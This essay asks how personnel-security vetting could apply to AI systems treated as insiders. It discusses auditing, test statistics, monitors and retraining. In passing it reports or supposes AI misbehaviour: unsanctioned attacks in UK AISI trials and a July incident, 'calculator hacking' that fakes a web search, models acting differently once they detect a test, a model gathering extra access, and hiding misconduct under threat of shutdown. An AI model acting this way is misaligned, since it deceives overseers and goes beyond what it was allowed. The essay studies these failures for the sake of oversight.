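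Both companies still decide which assessors to let in and what to do about their findings. If an assessor reports that a model has crossed a danger threshold the company set for itself, the company may reply that this case should not count. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that companies should honour such thresholds even then, because people who are rushing to release a model will find reasons to make an exception.

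Outside auditing is about to become more common. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may spend their first month without an agreed standard.

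## Which lessons from vetting people carry over to AI systems?

The auditors AI companies are now hiring have only a few years of practice to draw on, so some writers suggest that they borrow from personnel security, the work of protecting organisations from their own staff. Two of them are Paul Martin, who once ran the British agency that advises on protective security, and Sarah Mercer, who studies AI at the Alan Turing Institute. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and they point out that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person".

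### A CV, a criminal record and a nationality

Martin and Mercer divide personnel security into measures taken before an organisation trusts someone, measures taken afterwards, and foundations such as governance and culture that support both. They accept that none of the usual checks on job applicants applies directly to AI systems, but they suggest some counterparts. These also appear in a journal version of the article, *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (2025).

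| Check on a person | Possible counterpart for an AI system |
|---|---|
| CV | The model card, a document describing a model's purpose and test results |
| Criminal record | A register of wrongdoing by AI systems, perhaps kept by UK AISI |
| Nationality and education | Where the developer designed and trained the system |
| Debts and bad company | Corrupt training data, or the values instilled in later training |
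| Psychological assessment | Tests for lasting traits, such as a tendency to flatter users |
| Reports from colleagues | Checks on its work by models from other companies |

The criminal record is the most useful of these ideas and also the hardest to apply. The July incident would have been an obvious first entry. UK AISI found 19 cases of unsanctioned behaviour in 122 runs by seven models (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). But a person with a conviction remains the same person, while a developer can replace a model with a new version that behaves differently. Anthropic has since produced Mythos 5.1, which attacked far less often than Mythos 5 in UK AISI's simulated exercises. Applying the old model's record to the new one would give the developer no credit for fixing the problem, but starting a new record would let any developer erase the old one with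 a small update. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the old entry open until the new model has faced the situations in which its predecessor failed.

A system's origin may be better evidence in vetting than a person's nationality, because a developer controls a model's training far more closely than a country controls its citizens' upbringing. The model card is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company selling the model usually writes it.

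Martin and Mercer say that most known human insiders became active after joining, and they expect that AI systems could also become harmful after deployment. This could happen when a developer updates the model, well-meaning staff keep adding to its instructions, or an outsider slips in malicious ones. Employees also tend to collect access rights as they change jobs, because nobody cancels the old ones. An AI system could collect access too, by telling a manager that it cannot finish its work without more.

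### Are AI insiders "functionally indistinguishable" from human ones?

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) apply the comparison to the US government in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network. They note that AI models now run on classified military networks and that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, has reached more than 1.3 million users. Most insider-risk rules still refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover AI models. Pistillo and colleagues want the government to test models under the actual conditions of the job, monitor them continuously, and define which behaviour would disqualify a model from access.

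One paper argues that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. This is reasonable as a claim about harm, since a leaked war plan does the same damage whether a clerk or a model sent it. The paper defines insider risk as authorised access combined with actions that can damage national security, and it does not require a bad motive. That lets an agency cut off a dangerous model without first deciding whether a model can have motives. But it also makes the claim easy to satisfy. A faulty backup program that leaked secret files would meet the same definition, even though it has little else in common with a clerk.

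The memorandum concludes that models have become functionally indistinguishable from human personnel. This is wrong if it means that the same safeguards will work on both. Pistillo and colleagues concede that models that misbehave in contrived tests may not misbehave in use.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the analogy to human insiders "precise" and concludes that no test before deployment can detect an AI insider. That conclusion follows only because the paper defines an AI insider as a system that passes such tests. How far methods for vetting people will work on AI systems depends on how the two differ.

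### Testing one candidate thousands of times

Martin and Mercer note that AI models are endlessly patient and that automated tests run very quickly. Steve Kelly (2025), a retired FBI agent, explained in *Control & Computer Security* that investigators normally need good grounds before they run a sting on an employee, since they might entrap someone who would otherwise have stayed honest. The law allows more testing of AI models, which have no constitutional rights that would prevent such a sting.

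Stings on people are also expensive. Buck Shlegeris, the AI safety researcher interviewing Kelly, compared an AI system to an employee who lives for a million years, on whom an employer could justify spending 1,000 person-years of stings. That would be 0.1% of the system's working life, the equivalent of about two weeks in a 40-year human career.

Testers can also return a model to an earlier moment and change one fact, as the researchers who investigated the July attack did. Nobody can rerun April 1985 without Aldrich Ames's debts to see whether he would still walk into the Soviet embassy. A developer can also keep testing a model it has decided not to release, which partly makes up for the kind of missing outcomes that limit human vetting, but it will not learn how the model would have behaved with real power.

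### Ten thousand clean trials

Suppose a model completes 10,000 trials without a failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate is below 3/10,000, or 0.03%, with 95% confidence. If each of GenAI.mil's 1.3 million users made one request a day, a model at that limit would fail about 390 times a day.

The 0.03% figure is only an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon may do a few thousand operations in a career, so that limit would be reassuring. A widely used AI model can be used that many times within minutes.

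Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out when a clean record is strong evidence. Compare two hypotheses, that a model fails at a rate p and that it fails at half that rate. After n clean trials, the odds in favour of the worse hypothesis change by a factor of

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

If a flawed system fails once in 1,000 trials, 10,000 clean trials divide the odds that a system has the flaw by about 150. If it fails once in a million, they reduce those odds by only half of one per cent. The same clean record can therefore be excellent evidence against a common failure but almost worthless against a rare one. Kaur concludes that adding test questions cannot realistically certify that the rarest harms are absent, so this requires another kind of evidence.

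The trials must also be independent. Suppose the testers got their 10,000 trials by running 100 situations 100 times each, and whether the model fails depends almost entirely on the situation. They then have only about 100 independent trials, and the limit rises to 3%, or up to 30,000 failures in a million uses. This is a realistic worry, since Mythos 5 attacked in every sample of one version of the simulated July incident.

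Published results do not always allow this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of 0% may be rounded, so without the number of trials, readers cannot be sure there were no failures. Souly and colleagues, for example, found no confirmed sabotage by four models, but how reassuring that is depends on how many independent chances the models had to commit sabotage.

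### Do the trials resemble real use?

Even millions of clean trials are weak evidence about real use if they differ from it in some way that matters. OpenAI has tried to measure the difference. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, then compared the results with real conversations after release.

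Williams and colleagues' forecasts of how often AI models misbehave come closer to a fair track record than most human vetting does. The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates it would check them against, and it could observe the outcomes within months. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the team predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

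The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. If the rate in real use were 21 times the rate in trials, the limit of 300 failures in a million uses would become 6,300.

Williams and colleagues do not claim that their method would work after a sudden increase in what a model can do, which is what happens when a developer gives it more autonomy. The method can also miss rare disasters, since a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

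Their results also show how artificial conventional tests look. When they asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. A model that can tell tests from real use may behave differently in the two, and more tests of the same sort won't reveal this. Kaur notes that if a model follows one policy whenever it detects a test, that policy limits what all the tests together can show.

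New kinds of failure are harder still, because testers do not know what to count. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) compare testers to naturalists recording species. If the last few hundred animals included several new species, there are probably many more to find. Their method puts an upper limit on the chance that the next use will produce a type of failure nobody has yet seen, and testers can stop once that limit is low enough. In the method's basic form, the limit holds only if the test tasks are a random sample of real ones. Li and colleagues can adjust for a difference between the two, but only if someone knows how real tasks will differ from the tests.

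### Reading and retraining a model

A polygraph examiner has to infer what is happening in a person's mind from sweat and heartbeat. A developer can record every number a model computes, although the numbers are hard to interpret. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes one attempt to interpret them, in which Anthropic studied whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 was aware that it was being evaluated. Knowing this would help testers judge whether its good behaviour was a response to the test.

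When harmful actions are rare, most of the actions a monitor flags can still be harmless. Suppose a monitor flags 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, and that one action in 10,000 is harmful. Only about one flagged action in 100 will be harmful. These false alarms matter much less than they would with employees, because holding an action back for review doesn't ruin anyone's career. An organisation with enough reviewers can therefore hold back a model's action on much weaker evidence than it would need to suspend a member of staff. Rejecting the whole model calls for stronger evidence, since its developer may have spent a great deal on it.

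A developer can also retrain a model that misbehaves, which is an advantage over trying to reform a dishonest official. But retraining can make a clean test record misleading. A model that fails in 0.03% of trials has about a 5% chance of getting through 10,000 trials without a failure. If the developer makes 20 equally bad versions and tests each one separately, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a clean record. The developer may then sincerely believe that the last round of training fixed the problem. To guard against this, an outside assessor should keep some tests secret until the developer has settled on a final version, and should report how many versions failed before it.

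A clean record from before retraining is also weaker evidence of how a model will behave afterward. A retrained model deserves at least as much suspicion as a missile officer returning from a long absence, and Martin and Mercer warn of new risks if updates get less scrutiny than the original system did. Between updates, a model may be more stable than a person because its trained parameters usually stay fixed. Years of flattery cannot gradually corrupt it as they might a minister, though its instructions and stored notes can still change how it behaves.

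### One verdict for every copy

Suppose each decision to trust someone has a one in 1,000 chance of being a mistake. An agency that hires 1,000 people will have one untrustworthy employee on average, surrounded by hundreds of trustworthy colleagues who may notice. An agency that runs 1,000 copies of one model will also have one untrustworthy copy on average, but there is a 99.9% chance that all the copies are trustworthy and a 0.1% chance that none are.

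The second arrangement is worse if 1,000 bad workers together can do more than 1,000 times as much harm as one. They probably can, because they would have no trustworthy colleagues to stop them. The copies would all share whatever disposition the vetting had missed, though they might not misbehave at the same moment, since they would be doing different tasks.

When copies of an AI system share a disposition, catching one is a warning about all of them, and one correction can fix them all. But the shared disposition also makes it harder to limit the risk during an investigation. An agency that suspects an employee can move them to harmless work while it investigates. Shlegeris pointed out to Kelly that suspicion of an AI system falls on every copy, and that it is hard to fire them all at once.

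It also means that two copies of a model cannot replace the two people who must act together to launch a nuclear weapon. In the earlier example of an unauthorised launch, requiring a second person cut the risk from one in 1,000 to one in a million, but requiring a second copy of the same model might not cut it at all. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different companies to check one another. This is better, but models trained on similar data in similar ways may share faults. If the second model has a 10% chance of misbehaving whenever the first does, the risk is one in 10,000, 100 times higher than with two independent people.

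A second copy may still be useful if it has a different job. Mythos 5 could describe the July attack as harmful when researchers questioned it, so another copy whose only job was to review the plan might have objected. Such a review would protect against a model that gets carried away by a task, but not against one whose copies would all conceal the same plan.

### Nothing to lose

Fear of prison, disgrace and what would happen to their family keeps some people whom no vetting process could have picked out from selling secrets. Martin and Mercer say it is unclear whether anyone could meaningfully hold an AI system accountable, and that there is no agreement on who should be accountable instead. They discuss deterrence only as a way to stop outsiders from planting or manipulating AI insiders.

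A developer can train a model to avoid certain acts, and may threaten to retrain it or shut it down, but nobody has shown that either deters a model the way fear of prison deters people. A model trained to value its own survival might respond to such a threat by hiding its misconduct better. It would be safer to assume that deterrence will not work on the model and to put pressure on the people who build and deploy it, who can be fined or sent to prison.

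AI systems also lack some of the usual human motives for betrayal. Martin and Mercer note that these systems do not act on grievances against their managers, and a model has no mortgage or gambling debts. But the July attack shows that a model can be dangerous without such motives. The researchers suspect that training had made Mythos 5 too determined to finish its task.

Vetters have a rough base rate for human espionage and a long record of what people did with great power, even if vetters predicted it badly. No AI system has yet held comparable power for long enough to provide such a record. Without a base rate, evaluators can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a test result should change their opinion of a model, but not what that opinion should have been before the test. The evidence may grow quickly because developers release new models every few months, but much of it will concern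 models that have already been replaced.

### Is the human record a poor precedent?

A sceptic could say that all this makes the human record nearly useless. Human vetting works as well as it does because examiners and candidates are both human. An adjudicator who has never met an applicant still knows roughly how debt, drinking and divorce affect people. If a calm, sober officer explains convincingly why he must not fire a missile without orders, that is some evidence that he won't. But a correct answer from Mythos 5 about the harm of an attack was very poor evidence that it would not attack. Martin and Mercer acknowledge that there is no science of AI psychology comparable to the more than a century of research on people.

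The sceptic can add that human institutions rely on individuals being weak. A would-be tyrant has to sleep, grows old and needs thousands of others to obey him. Even Caesar needed his soldiers' obedience to invade Italy. A capable model can work around the clock in thousands of copies, and may not need to persuade anyone to join it. Safeguards designed for one bad officer in a mostly loyal army may fail completely against it.

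Even for people, many personnel security practices have only limited evidence behind them, as Martin and Mercer themselves say. Copying these practices for AI could give developers a system that looks rigorous but isn't.

These objections are strong against any lesson that depends on judging the candidate's character. The AI equivalents of an interview, an honesty questionnaire or a search for suspicious debts should count for little until somebody shows that they predict an AI system's behaviour.

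They are much weaker against lessons about the institution, because the people who decide whether to trust an AI system are still human. A manager with a product to launch has the same reason to overlook a bad result as the Air Force major who was short of guards. A warning can still get milder as it passes from one official to the next. Kelly advises organisations with high-risk missions to assume that an insider is already present, whether they arrived with bad intentions or changed later. This works even if nobody understands the insider's mind. He also recommends keeping the team that looks for insiders somewhat independent of the security department, since a department should not be the only judge of its own vetting.

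Some institutional safeguards need redesign before anyone uses them with copies of a model. The two-person rule works only if the two people are unlikely to go wrong together, and reporting by colleagues works only if the colleagues do not share the same fault. But an organisation can write down its predictions, limit access and keep the power to withdraw that access without knowing anything about the candidate's psychology.

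Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to revoke a model's access promptly when it shows disqualifying behaviour. This is hard if an agency has handed most of its routine work to the model, because revoking access could bring the office to a halt. The official in charge would then be under the same kind of pressure as those who vetted Peter Mandelson after his appointment had been announced, and might accept a risk that would have been unacceptable a year earlier. To avoid this, the agency should decide what would disqualify the model before it comes to depend on it, and keep enough trained staff or a different model ready to take over.
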